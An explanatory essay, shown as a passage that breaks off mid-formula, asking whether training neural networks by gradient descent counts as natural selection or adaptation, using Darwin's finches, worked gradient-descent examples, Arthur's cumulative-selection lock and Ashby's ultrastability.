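# Is machine learning adaptation? Natural selection, gradient descent and the goals of trained systems

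## What adaptation, selection and gradient descent mean

In biology, adaptation is the process by which living things come to fit their circumstances, and an adaptation is a feature that results from it, such as the webbing on a duck's foot. Biologists explain such features by natural selection, in which ancestors with the feature left more descendants than those without it. Machine learning also produces things that fit their circumstances. An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It starts out useless but can end up translating text or recognising faces. Programmers use a procedure called training to find the values of the parameters, rather than working them out by hand.

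Because training resembles evolution, people are inclined to describe it in evolutionary language. They ask what a network's parts are for and what the whole network aims at, as biologists do with organs and animals. But most training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes a single network rather than breeding new ones. Whether evolutionary language fits this process depends on what the words mean, and "adaptation" already has several meanings.

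### Senses of "adaptation"

Evolutionary biologists use "adaptation" for both a process and its products. Kennesaw State University's *Definitions of Adaptation*, a teaching sheet modified from a 1998 work by Futuyma, defines the process as "becoming adapted" and the product as any feature that raises an organism's reproductive success compared with some other feature the organism might have had. This definition of the product depends only on the feature's effects. In *Sex and Death*, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) instead define an adaptation by its history, as a trait that exists because natural selection favoured it. Their example is the eye-blink reflex, which exists because it protected the eyes of ancestral organisms. They call a trait "adaptive" if it raises its bearer's fitness. A helpful mutation that arose this morning is therefore adaptive but not yet an adaptation, because selection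 has had no time to act on it. The historical sense matters most for machine learning because calling something an adaptation in this sense is a claim about why it exists.

According to the Kennesaw State sheet, physiologists instead use "adaptation" for the gradual and reversible adjustment of one organism's body under environmental stress. A mountaineer who makes more red blood cells after a few weeks at altitude has adapted in this sense, but her children don't inherit the change. Palomar College's teaching material on human biology calls such changes "adjustments" and keeps "adaptations" for inheritable genetic change in a population. It also notes that some adjustments are mostly permanent, because environmental stress in childhood can alter growth in ways that an adult body does not undo. Reversibility is therefore a poor test for what one may call lifetime adaptation, which is distinguished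 by happening within one individual rather than over generations. Learning is also lifetime adaptation. Physiologists do not seem to have settled on a definition, judging by *Defining adaptation within applied physiology* (Debevec, Longman and Bourgois, 2024), whose subtitle is a question about whether there is room for improvement.

Engineers use the word "adaptation" even more loosely. An adaptive filter, of the kind that removes echo from a telephone line, keeps adjusting its settings to reduce the error in its output. John Holland's 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* is much closer to biology. It set out what people now call genetic algorithms, in which a computer keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones, and recombines and mutates the copies. In "low-rank adaptation", a developer fits a large language model to a new task by freezing its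 existing parameters and training a small set of added ones. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, about 16.8 million numbers, the addition might be two thin strips holding some 65,000 between them. There is only one model throughout, not a population. In all three cases the system comes to fit its task better, but the word "adaptation" alone doesn't specify how.

### Natural selection, worked through on finches

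For the evolutionary sense one needs to know what natural selection requires. According to Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, perhaps the most commonly cited summary comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, which in plainer words are these:

1. Individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology or behaviour.
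2. The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, depending on the environment.
3. Fitness is heritable, so that parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who also do.

As long as all of this holds, the population will evolve.

The medium ground finches of Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos, show the principles at work. Peter and Rosemary Grant began following these birds in the 1970s. According to The Open University's *Natural selection in Darwin's finches*, a drought in 1977 left many plants with few or no seeds, and the finch population fell from about 1,400 to a few hundred. Small seeds became very rare, and only birds with large beaks could crack the large, thick-husked seeds that remained.

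Beak depth, the distance from the top of the beak to the bottom, already varied before the drought. Stratton (2008), in *Case Studies in Evolutionary Ecology*, tabulates 751 birds in classes from under 7 mm to over 12 mm. Survival also varied with beak depth. About 5% of the birds between 8 and 9 mm lived through the drought, compared with 23% of those between 10 and 11 mm and 36% of those between 11 and 12 mm. None of the five birds with the largest beaks survived, but five is too few to tell us much. The average beak depth was 9.31 mm before the drought and 9.84 mm among the survivors.

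That gap of 0.53 mm is selection but not yet evolution, as Stratton points out. Evolution requires the next generation to differ, which depends on inheritance. Peter Boag, a graduate student on the Grants' team, had compared the beaks of offspring with the average of their two parents and found a slope of 0.78 in the 1976 data. For every extra millimetre in the parents, the offspring had on average 0.78 mm more. Breeders multiply the gap by the slope to predict how much the next generation will change. Here 0.53 × 0.78 comes to 0.41, so the chicks hatched after the drought should have averaged 9.72 mm, and they actually averaged 9.70 mm.

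In *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches*, Grant and Grant compared predicted and observed changes across ten episodes of selection on beak size and shape in two finch species, and found a correlation of 0.83. Over the decades, though, the direction of selection kept changing with the food supply. The medium ground finch experienced selection for larger size and for smaller size equally often. The beaks had no fixed target to approach, because which beak was better depended on which seeds were available.

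The average beak changed because some finches died and others bred, not because any finch's beak grew. The genetic variants for deep beaks were already in the population, so the drought changed their frequency without producing a new structure. Some biologists require more than that before they call a change adaptation. Lloyd's *Adaptation* discusses a population of moths in which birds ate more of one colour form, so that the dark form came to dominate. The dominance of dark moths is an adaptation if the word covers any fitness-raising outcome of selection, but not if it requires engineering, the building-up of something new. Building up takes cumulative selection, in which each new batch of variation starts from what the last round kept. On Darwin's account, this is how a light-sensitive patch could become an eye.

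Lewontin's principles are deliberately general. They name no mechanism of inheritance, so they don't require genes. They don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. Lewontin even applies the principles to molecules. In experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, strands of RNA copied themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme, and a mutant strand appeared that resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1, so selection favoured the mutant. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so selection favoured neither.

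This generality makes it reasonable to ask about neural networks, but the principles are not precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* points out that Lewontin reworded them in 1978, so that offspring had to inherit traits rather than fitness, and it collects counterexamples to both versions. Some populations evolve without meeting the conditions. Others meet them and do not evolve, because selection holds several variants in balance. The principles work well for clear cases like the finches, but less well for deciding doubtful ones.

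### Gradient descent

Training begins with a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from what its developers want. For each parameter, gradient descent calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves the parameter a small way in the direction that lowers the loss.

A single parameter is enough to show it. Let the parameter be *x* and the loss be (*x* − 3)², which is zero when *x* is 3 and grows on either side. The slope of this curve at any point is 2(*x* − 3). The rule is to multiply the slope by a small step size, here 0.1, and subtract the result from *x*. Starting at *x* = 0:

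| Steps taken | *x* | Loss | Slope | Next change in *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | −6 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 5.76 | −4.8 | +0.48 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 3.69 | −3.84 | +0.384 |
| 3 | 1.464 | 2.36 | −3.07 | +0.307 |

Each step moves *x* a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, so the changes get smaller. After twenty steps *x* is about 2.97. With a step size of 0.5 instead of 0.1, *x* would reach 3 in one step, but with a step size of 1 it would alternate between 6 and 0 forever.

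The rule uses only the slope at the current value of *x*. It doesn't use the fact that the answer is 3, which a reader can see from the formula. It therefore works on networks whose best settings nobody knows, but it can also stop at a setting that no small change improves, even though a better one exists far away.

The rule is the same with many parameters. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, writes it as *s* → *s* − η∇*L*, where *s* is all the parameters together, *L* is the loss, ∇*L* (the gradient) is the list of slopes, one per parameter, and η is the step size, usually called the learning rate. In practice, each step estimates the slopes from a random sample of the training data, because computing the loss on all of it would take too long. This version is called *stochastic* gradient descent.

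Backpropagation gets all the slopes from one run forwards through the network and one pass backwards. They could also be found by nudging one parameter at a time and rerunning the network to see how the loss changes, but for a network with a billion parameters that would take a billion extra runs per step. As an example, consider a toy network that multiplies its input by *a* and the result by *b*. If the input is 2, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 3, the middle value is 1 and the output is 3. If the right output is 5 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 4.

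The backward pass starts at the output, where the slope of the loss is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. The output is *b* times the middle value. The middle value is 1, so the slope for *b* is −4 × 1 = −4, and *b* is 3, so the slope for the middle value is −4 × 3 = −12. The middle value is *a* times the input, so the slope for *a* is −12 × 2 = −24. Each layer reuses the slope computed for the layer after it, which saves computation. A step of size 0.01 moves *b* to 3.04 and *a* to 0.74. The output becomes about 4.5, and the loss falls from 4 to 0.25.

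Gradient descent updates a single network, without making a second one or trying out changes and discarding them. Evolution strategies, a different family of methods, randomly perturb all the parameters to make a batch of variants, score each variant, and move the parameters towards those of the variants that scored better. They can train the same networks but usually need much more computation.

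### Kinds of training

In supervised learning, every example comes with its correct output. A network that learns to tell photographs of dogs from those of cats is trained on pictures that people have labelled, and the loss measures how far the network's answer is from the label.

Developers first train (or "pretrain") large language models on a similar task, predicting the next word of a text. No one has to label the text, because it already contains the word that comes next. The network gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every possible next fragment of a word), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual one. The loss is about 1.39 if that probability was 0.25, and about 0.69 if it was 0.5. Training repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

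In reinforcement learning, the system acts and a reward signal scores the result, often after many steps, without a correct output for comparison. A chess program may learn only that it won, and not which of its forty moves helped. The reward comes from outside the network, from the rules of a game or from a checker, and backpropagation generally cannot run through it. One common solution is to let the network choose its actions partly at random, then use gradient descent to make the actions that preceded above-average reward more likely. Suppose a language model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and a checker accepts two. In the simplest version, training makes every word choice in those two answers somewhat more likely, including the irrelevant ones, and every word choice in the other six less likely. The system's actions therefore involve real trial and error, but its parameters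 still change by calculated steps. Developers of language models usually apply all of these methods to the same network in turn, starting with pretraining.

### Functions, and two questions

Biologists who call a trait an adaptation will usually also say what it is *for*. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, even though the noise is useful to doctors. The selected-effects theory explains this difference by history. Roughly, as Garson puts it in *How to be a function pluralist*, a trait's function is whatever selection favoured it for. Hearts exist today because ancestral hearts that pumped blood kept their owners alive to reproduce, and the noise was a by-product. The theory also makes sense of malfunction, since a heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping. Garson notes that biologists sometimes use "function" to mean only a part's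 causal role, which is what it now contributes to some capacity of the system, whatever its history. For example, one study examined how eyespots on butterfly wings currently help butterflies survive by drawing attacks away from vital organs. Tim Caro and colleagues, by contrast, investigated why zebras have stripes, and concluded that the function of stripes is to deter biting flies. If they are right, the stripes have that function even on a zebra in a zoo without flies.

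Functions belong primarily to parts and traits, while goals belong to whole systems. Tugby's *Teleology*, a survey of ends and purposes in nature, shows how the two can fit together with the example of a thermostat, which is arguably a goal-directed system and contains a metal strip whose function is to gauge temperature. Tugby adds that scientists who talk about goal-directed systems are not implying that every such system is a purposeful agent.

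A trained network has parts that do useful work, and its behaviour often looks directed at something. The process that produced both resembles the finches' in its results, but like the mountaineer's, it happens to a single individual. Is that process adaptation in the sense biologists use to explain a trait, or in some other sense? And does the answer bear on what a trained system is for, or what it aims at?

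## Whether gradient descent is a selection process

The finches' beaks got deeper because birds with shallow beaks died, whereas a network gets better because a calculation changes its parameters, and no other network has to do worse. This difference doesn't settle whether training is selection, because immunologists and psychologists also speak of selection inside a single animal during its lifetime, with no animals being born or dying, and many of them mean it literally. A fair test needs a definition of selection broad enough to include those cases, and philosophers have proposed several.

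### Selection inside one body

Darden and Cain (1989), in *Selection Type Theories*, defined selection by taking natural selection and replacing its particulars with variables. The individuals in a set differ in whether they have some property, and they share an environment in which some factor makes that property matter. Because of the property, some of them interact with the environment differently and benefit, while the others suffer. Those that benefit may then reproduce more. Interacting differently is not enough without the benefit. Toads with longer tongues can catch insects from farther away, but when insects are plentiful they gain nothing, because every toad eats well.

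The same scheme fits the immune system. Blood contains many kinds of lymphocytes, white blood cells that carry different reactive sites on their surfaces. When a foreign substance enters the body, the cells whose sites happen to fit it become active and multiply, and the new cells release antibodies against it. Macfarlane Burnet proposed this theory of clonal selection in 1957. The population here consists of cells inside one person, and its make-up changes within that person's lifetime.

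So the fact that training happens to one network does not settle the matter. It does mean that anyone who calls training selection has to say what the population is. The simplest suggestion is that the individuals are whole networks:

| Darden and Cain's condition | Finches in the drought | One network under gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| A set of individuals exists | The birds of Daphne Major | There is one network |
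| They differ in some property | Beak depth | There is no other network to differ from |
| A factor in the environment makes the property matter | Large, hard seeds | The training data and the loss |
| Some benefit and others suffer | Deep-beaked birds eat and others starve | The network has a loss, but no rival has a higher or lower one |
| Those that benefit reproduce more | More chicks with deep beaks | The same network continues with new parameters |

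The main problem is in the first two rows. Before the network is exposed to the training data, there is no set of variants for the data to favour or disfavour. The lack of reproduction is a lesser problem, because Darden and Cain have a name, "election", for processes that are otherwise like selection but lack a reproductive step.

Darden and Cain treat selection as one kind of answer to the more general problem of how one thing comes to fit another. The alternative they describe is an *instructive* theory, in which no variants exist beforehand and the environment somehow supplies directions for building the right form. Linus Pauling proposed such a theory of antibodies in 1940. He thought that the body used the foreign substance as a template to shape a matching antibody. Molecular biologists refuted this theory once they had worked out how cells make proteins. The inheritance of acquired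 characteristics is another instructive theory, and nobody found a mechanism that would make it work.

Gradient descent looks like an instructive process that does have a mechanism. In the toy network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, backpropagation turned one error in the output into a slope of −24 for *a* and −4 for *b*. Those slopes determine which way each parameter should move and how far relative to the other. No rival values of *a* and *b* were needed. The error, passed backwards through the network, determines the change itself, so the environment does more than accept or reject finished variants.

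This also distinguishes training from the mountaineer's extra red blood cells. Darden and Cain discuss bacteria that start making lactose-digesting enzymes when lactose appears. Biologists first called this "enzyme adaptation", but the genes were already there and the lactose only switched them on. The mountaineer's response is preprogrammed in the same way. A network that learns to recognise dogs had no ready-made dog recogniser for a signal to switch on, so its training builds more than acclimatisation does, even though both happen to one individual.

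A process can produce complexity without discarding variants, since gradient descent produces networks that translate languages without discarding any networks along the way. In *A general account of selection*, Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001) compared biological evolution, the immune system and learning by reward. They concluded that all three are extremely wasteful, and that this is the main reason they can generate complexity and novelty. That may be true of the processes they studied, but it isn't a general rule about complexity.

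### Counting each state as a generation

A network in training passes through thousands of states, one per step, and perhaps these form a population in which each state is a generation. Hull and colleagues define selection as "repeated cycles of replication, variation and environmental interaction", arranged so that the interaction makes some things replicate more than others. If the network after a step counts as a modified copy of the network before it, training has cycles somewhat like these.

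Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, gives three conditions that any copy must meet: it shares some properties with the original, the original causes it to exist, and it would lack some of the shared properties if the original had lacked them. Successive states of a network easily meet these conditions, because each new parameter is the old one plus a small change. Kingsbury warns that the conditions are too weak to guarantee copying. If last week's dinner gave someone the energy to get this week's, the two dinners meet all three conditions, but the second is not a copy of the first. Still, a network after one step resembles its predecessor much more closely than most offspring resemble a parent, so we may as well count it as a copy.

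Gradient descent still doesn't meet the definition, because no state of the network replicates more than any other. Each state has exactly one successor, whether its loss is high or low. Suppose an island had only one finch at a time, and each finch left one chick with a slightly better beak than its own and then died. Beaks would improve steadily, but not because some finches outbred others. Something else would have to be making each chick's beak better, and in gradient descent that is the slope of the loss.

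Kingsbury gives an example of unequal success without copying. Waves grind soft rocks on a beach into sand sooner than hard ones, so after a while mostly hard rocks are left. The rocks do not make new rocks, and Kingsbury calls this sorting rather than selection. Nobody would say that a rock's hardness is *for* surviving the waves. The states of a network have the opposite defect, since on a generous reading they are copied, but they do not differ in success.

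Godfrey-Smith would probably resist a plain yes or no on whether gradient descent is a selection process. His book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* defines a Darwinian population as a collection of particular things that can evolve by natural selection, but allows for degrees. O'Connor's review of the book (2015) explains that Godfrey-Smith places populations in a space whose axes measure the properties that matter for this kind of evolution. Paradigm cases, which can evolve new and useful structures, occupy one region, while minimal cases and marginally Darwinian ones lie elsewhere. He treats competition to reproduce as a central property, a claim that *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* defends and develops.

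A single network has very faithful inheritance from step to step but no competition, so it is a marginal case at best. Evolution strategies come closer to selection because their variants compete for influence on the next set of parameters, but the variants don't have offspring of their own, since the method blends them into one new network. Genetic algorithms are closer still to the finches because they copy the better candidates individually. Godfrey-Smith's scheme is worth using because it can rank these methods, even if gradient descent turns out to be a marginal case.

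### Does the group change, or does each member?

Lewontin described the same difference as one between two kinds of explanation. When astronomers say that stars evolve, they mean that each star goes through a series of changes as it ages. A group of stars looks different after a billion years because every star in it has changed. A finch population can change even though no finch does, because its members differ from the start and only some survive. The astronomers' kind of explanation is developmental (Lewontin's word was "transformational"), and the Grants' kind is variational.

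The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the contrast in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a classroom in which every child reads at third-grade level. A developmental explanation would describe the lessons and practice that brought each child to that level. A variational explanation might be that the school admits to this room only children who already read at that level. Both explain why everyone in the room reads at third-grade level. But the admission rule doesn't explain why any particular child reads that well, because the child could already do so before being admitted.

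The usual explanation of why a trained network can tell dogs from cats describes how each batch of photographs altered its parameters, much as we might explain a child's abilities by describing the child's lessons. Training a single network by gradient descent is therefore development rather than selection, if selection means choosing from a group whose members have different abilities. If a developer trained a thousand networks and kept the best, that choice would explain why this network is in use, but not how it came to recognise dogs.

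The philosopher Karen Neander rejected the lesson that Sober drew from the classroom. She argued that cumulative selection differs from a single round of admissions, because what selection keeps in one round affects which variants can appear in the next. Eyes as complex as ours would have been very unlikely to arise if selection had not preserved simpler ones. If she is right, variational explanations can explain more about the origin of an individual's traits than the classroom suggests. They would still begin with a population, however, so her objection doesn't make the explanation of a single network's traits variational.

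A more serious complication is that one event can be developmental at one level and variational at another. When a person becomes immune to a virus, the change in the person consists of some of their cells outbreeding others. A network also has many parts, and if training strengthened some at the expense of others, the explanation could be developmental for the network and variational for the parts. The classroom test can't rule that out, because whether this happens depends on what goes on inside networks during training.

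### Pigeons, tomatoes and the capital of France

Philosophers have already had a similar argument about whether animal learning, which happens within a lifetime, is a selection process. Some wanted to call it one so that learned beliefs, like hearts, could have functions. Kingsbury took the definition of selection from Hull and colleagues, relaxed it to allow less accurate copying, and checked which of several kinds of learning met it.

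The best case is *operant conditioning*, in which rewards make a behaviour more frequent. A pigeon in a box scratches the floor, flaps about and sometimes happens to peck a button that delivers food. Over time it pecks the button more and does the other things less. The behaviours vary, the box rewards one of them, and that one multiplies. This description relies on an unusual view of behaviour. According to *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process*, a change in behaviour counts as descent with modification only if it is a change in the make-up of a population of behaviours. Simon and Hessen accept this view in *Selection as a Domain-general Evolutionary Process* and defend learning as an evolutionary process in its own right.

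Kingsbury's next example is a gardener who learns over five years how to grow tomatoes. The gardener drops a variety that does badly, keeps the other, tries more and less acidic soil, and finally adds nutrients to the more acidic soil. The successive hypotheses seem to form a family tree, with some branches dying out. But once the gardener believes the winning hypothesis, it stops producing modified versions of itself, so the most successful hypothesis has no offspring. One can avoid this problem by counting each year's planting as the thing that reproduces. Then it is unclear whether one planting is a copy of the last or whether both simply come from the same belief, as two red blood cells come from the same bone marrow without either being the other's descendant. Kingsbury concludes that trial-and-error learning *may* sometimes be selection, and notes that even this conclusion requires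 a carefully constructed example.

Much learning is not a selection process. Someone who reads in a book that Paris is the capital of France comes to believe it without weighing competing hypotheses against the evidence. Kingsbury therefore concludes that operant conditioning probably counts as selection, some trial-and-error learning possibly does, and learning from testimony definitely does not.

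Artiga (2010), in *Learning and Selection Processes*, mostly agrees. He accepts an example from the philosopher Carolyn Price in which a lion cub learns to hunt by watching older lions, before it has had any success or failure of its own. But he defends operant conditioning as real selection, and argues that it can give an animal's behaviour new functions. His example is Eric, a rat in a box where pressing a lever brings food whenever a light is on. Rats did not evolve with levers and lights. They inherited at most a very general rule, which Artiga expresses as "do whatever gets reinforced". The history of rewards in the box explains why Eric presses the lever in particular.

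Price had objected that this leaves no room for learning the wrong thing. In Price's example, a mouse gets sick from eating blackberries spoiled by acid rain and avoids blackberries from then on, although they are the best food available to it. The mouse learned in the normal way, so if learning sets its own standard, the mouse made no mistake. Artiga answers that natural selection sets a further standard. It favoured learning mechanisms because they usually raised an animal's fitness, so learning goes wrong when its result doesn't raise fitness. Artiga can then hold both that learning develops capacities that natural selection produced and that some learning is also a new selection process.

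These examples carry over to machines, but how they apply depends on the kind of training. Supervised learning resembles reading about Paris, because the label or the next word of the text is given, and the network does not have to produce any answer before the correct one changes its parameters. The network does assign probabilities to the alternatives, but training adjusts all of those probabilities at once by calculation, without trying the alternatives out.

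Reinforcement learning resembles the pigeon's conditioning. When a checker accepts only some of a language model's answers to a problem, training makes answers like those more common. The answers vary, they interact with an environment, and some kinds become more common because of how they fared. If operant conditioning is selection, this seems to be selection too, though it is similarly unclear whether a later answer is a copy of an earlier one or just another product of the same network. However, the checker selects only among answers. The model still has a single set of parameters, which training moves along a slope. A defender of selection could therefore say that reinforcement learning selects among a model's behaviours while developing the model itself, but this description does not cover pretraining.

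### One lock with 23 wheels

All of these tests assume that selection needs several things to select among. Arthur denies this. On his account a system undergoes cumulative selection if three things are true of it:

1. Its features vary randomly over time.
2. Some of its states persist for longer than others.
3. The persistence of its current state is similar to that of its recent states.

He calls the last condition memory, and defines an adaptation as a feature value, or set of values, that makes a state more persistent. Changes that make the system's state more persistent last longer before other changes replace them, so the system will later tend to be in a persistent state. Natural selection is a special case in which the system is a whole population and its state is the list of its members' traits.

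To show that such a process can achieve something, Arthur adapts an example from Richard Dawkins and from Neander. A lock has 23 wheels, each with the letters A to Z, and opens on the phrase METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. There are 26²³ combinations, so a person who spins every wheel once a second and needs all the letters to be right at once should expect to wait about 10²⁵ years. Now suppose that each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter. In the worst case, the letters have to come right in order, and each takes 26 spins on average, so the expected wait is 23 × 26 = 598 seconds, or about ten minutes. If they can come right in any order, Arthur's formula gives roughly a minute and a half.

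There is only one lock throughout. Dawkins's version bred a population of phrases, but Arthur's calculation shows that the speed comes from keeping partial successes and doesn't require a population. He reasonably answers people who say that the word "selection" implies a population by pointing out that a diner can select a dish with only one copy of the menu. His definition still excludes some processes. Guessing the whole phrase afresh each time doesn't qualify because it keeps no memory of earlier guesses, and a stack of ever finer sieves doesn't qualify because it generates no new variation in the gravel.

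So changes in a single system can count as selection if variants appear one after another and the better ones stay. Arthur argues that stochastic gradient descent fits this description. The network is the system, and its features are the parameters, which the update rule varies with some randomness from the sampling of training data. The parameters usually change quickly far from the minimum of the loss, where the slopes are steep, and slowly near it, so better states last longer. A small learning rate provides the memory. Arthur says he includes this application mostly to stimulate ideas, and it is a weaker example than the lock.

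### Directed steps

Arthur anticipates the most obvious objection, that the steps are not random because the slope biases them towards lower loss. He replies that allowing for biased search does little harm, and compares it to selective breeding, where Lewontin's principles still hold even though people control the variation among the offspring.

But breeders control variation by choosing parents. A pigeon fancier who wants longer tail feathers waits for the birds to hatch, looks at their tails and breeds from those with the longest. Some of the chicks still have shorter tails than their parents. Gradient descent doesn't produce a range of variants like this to choose from. When *x* started at 0 and the best value was 3, the rule moved it to 0.6 without trying −0.6. The equivalent for the lock would be an arrow on every wheel, showing the shorter way round to the right letter. If all the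 wheels followed their arrows at one letter per second, the phrase would appear within 13 seconds. No wheel would have turned the wrong way, so there would be nothing to select.

A variant of the one-parameter example separates the effect of direction from the effect of persistence. Each step is still a fifth of the remaining distance, but a coin flip determines which way it goes. Arthur's conditions still hold, since the changes are random, they are smaller near the best value, and each state resembles the last. A step toward the best value, 3, multiplies the remaining distance by 0.8, and a step away multiplies it by 1.2, so one of each multiplies it by 0.96. After ten of each, the distance has fallen from 3 to about 2, whereas twenty steps of ordinary gradient descent reduce it to about 0.03.

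Arthur's mechanism is therefore real in this example, but it contributes very little. With more parameters it can contribute nothing. If the loss is a simple bowl and each step goes in a completely random direction, with a length one fifth of the remaining distance to the minimum, the typical distance stays the same with two parameters. It grows with three or more, because there are too many ways to move sideways. Ordinary gradient descent works with billions of parameters because it doesn't depend on steps happening to go in a good direction.

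The randomness in stochastic gradient descent is sampling error, which stays in the step whether it helps or not, so it is not the kind that Arthur needs either. Developers can remove it by computing the slopes on all of the data (full-batch gradient descent). The starting point then determines every step, as in the table for *x*, and the loss still falls. If training depended on random variation, removing it should have stopped the loss from falling.

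### Persistence and doing well

Measuring success by persistence has a separate problem. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their incoming signal is negative. Suppose one such unit takes its signal straight from the data, and the signal is negative for every training example, so the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its incoming parameters make no difference to the loss, so their slopes are zero and gradient descent never alters them (unless the developers have added a rule that shrinks all parameters regardless). By Arthur's definition, these parameter values are as well adapted as any can be, yet the unit contributes nothing, and different values might have made it useful.

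Arthur could reply that persistence belongs to the whole state of the network, not to one unit. But any state, good or bad, will persist once the learning rate is very low, and developers often lower it towards zero as training ends, as he mentions.

Arthur's treatment of the finches has the same gap. Let *p* be the share of birds with the better beak and *s* the size of its advantage. Arthur shows that when selection is weak, the population stays roughly the same for a time proportional to 1/(*sp*(1 − *p*)). Swapping *p* and 1 − *p* doesn't change this expression, so a population where 1% of the birds have the better beak persists as long as one where 99% have it. The first changes slowly because few birds have the better beak to pass on, and the second because few birds still lack it. Persistence measures how slowly a system is changing, which often goes with how well it is doing but is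 not the same thing.

### Trial and error

*Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (Nielson and Elton, 2021) makes the broader claim that most algorithms in artificial intelligence are Darwinian. It builds on Karl Popper, who thought that science advances by guessing and then refuting the guesses, and on Donald Campbell, who extended the idea to all growth of knowledge. Nielson and Elton call a process Darwinian if it proposes solutions to a problem, measures how good they are, and over time keeps the better ones. The proposals need not be random or inherit anything from earlier proposals. Campbell's example was a paramecium, a single-celled creature that tries one direction after another when blocked and keeps going in the first clear one.

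According to Nielson and Elton, deep learning contains two such processes, one inside the other. In the outer loop, someone picks training settings such as the learning rate, starts a network from random parameters, sees how well it does and tries again. The inner loop is gradient descent, which they describe as trying to move to better parameters.

The outer loop is ordinary trial and error, since developers compare the results and keep what works. The inner loop is not, because plain gradient descent adopts the new parameters without checking that they are better than the old ones. With a step size of 1, *x* went back and forth between 0 and 6 forever, with a loss of 9 at both. With a step size of 1.1, it would land farther from 3 every time, whereas the paramecium would turn round when things got worse. Nielson and Elton require only that a process keep better solutions "over time". Gradient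 descent with a sensible step size meets that condition, but so does anything else that improves step by step, including the lock with arrows.

Nielson and Elton do admit exceptions. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, can use either gradient descent or the normal equations, a set of formulas that give the best line directly. They count gradient descent as Darwinian but not the normal equations. In the one-parameter example, the direct method is to set the slope 2(*x* − 3) to zero and solve, which gives 3. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 also gives 3, in one step from any starting point. Both methods get the same answer from the same slope, so it is hard to see why only one should count as Darwinian.

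Some versions of gradient descent include a selection step. In a line search, the program calculates a direction, tests several step sizes along it and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Selection then determines how far the parameters move, though the direction still comes from the gradient. Evolution strategies also find the direction by testing variants, which accounts for much of the extra computation they need.

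## Accounts of adaptation that do not require selection

Gradient descent may be adaptation even if it is not selection, because some theorists define adaptation without referring to selection. A machine can meet one of their definitions but not another.

### Keeping within limits

The psychiatrist Ashby (1952) proposed an early definition of this kind in *Design for a Brain*. He wanted to explain how a brain made of mechanical parts could produce behaviour that suits an animal's surroundings. He called behaviour adaptive if it keeps the animal's essential variables within physiological limits. Di Paolo (2006) restates the definition in lecture slides and describes essential variables as quantities closely tied to survival, such as body temperature, blood sugar and oxygen intake.

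Blood sugar is an example. Below about 0.06% the tissues starve, and above about 0.18% the animal is harmed in other ways. If the level falls towards the lower limit, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose, and the animal gets hungry. If it rises too far, the pancreas releases more insulin and the liver takes glucose back out of the blood. Ashby applied the same test to learned behaviour. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may stalk it, sniff at it or walk into it. An experienced cat sits where its skin stays comfortably warm, and moves as the fire grows or dies down.

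Ashby's definition doesn't depend on how a behaviour arose, so a helpful reaction qualifies even if it first appeared this morning. But the definition leaves out reproduction. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims upriver, spawns and dies. Evolutionary biologists regard this as an adaptation, even though it permanently drives the fish's essential variables outside their limits. Ashby's definition therefore can't replace the historical one.

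The definition doesn't mention selection, but Ashby compared learning to natural selection, with stable patterns of behaviour replacing unstable ones. In the mechanism he called *ultrastability*, when an essential variable leaves its limits, the system rewires itself at random until the variable comes back. Suppose the variable is 1 unit away from its proper value, the limit is 10 units, and the wiring multiplies the error by 1.5 at every step. After six steps the error is 11.4, so the system picks a new multiplier at random. If it picks 0.5, the error shrinks to 5.7, then 2.8, and the system keeps that wiring because nothing triggers another change. It would also have kept 0.9, which shrinks the error more slowly. This is trial and error on a single system, but in this simple form each rewiring is a fresh guess, so it lacks the memory that Arthur requires for cumulative selection.

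Ashby thought that machines could be as adaptive as we please. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when the battery runs low meets his definition, if battery charge counts as an essential variable. It is harder to say what the essential variables of a network in training are. The loss is the obvious candidate, but no value of the loss destroys the network. If a developer could make the loss essential simply by declaring it so, any process that brings a number to a value somebody wants would count as adaptive.

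### Springs that give way

In *Natural Induction*, Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024) argue that a theory of adaptation should explain how a system's parts come to be arranged so well. They don't think it should aim to explain having many offspring, because that is already part of Darwin's explanation of adaptation. On their definition, a process is adaptation if it solves problems better than a hill-climber does and gets better at solving them with experience. A hill-climber takes small improving steps until no small step helps. They chose this standard because a ball rolling into the nearest dip would otherwise count as adapting.

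Their example is a set of masses on a frictionless plane, with springs joining many of the pairs. Each spring has a natural length and stores energy when stretched or squeezed. Usually the springs can't all have their natural lengths at once. Three springs with natural lengths of 10, 10 and 30 can't form a triangle, for instance, so at least one must stay under strain. The masses move until the forces on them balance, which at this stage is only hill-climbing. A large network has many resting arrangements, some much more strained than others, and the starting positions determine which one it reaches.

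Real springs also creep: a spring that stays stretched for a long time becomes slightly longer. The model's rule for this is

d*l*/d*t* = (*k*/γ)(*r* − *l*),

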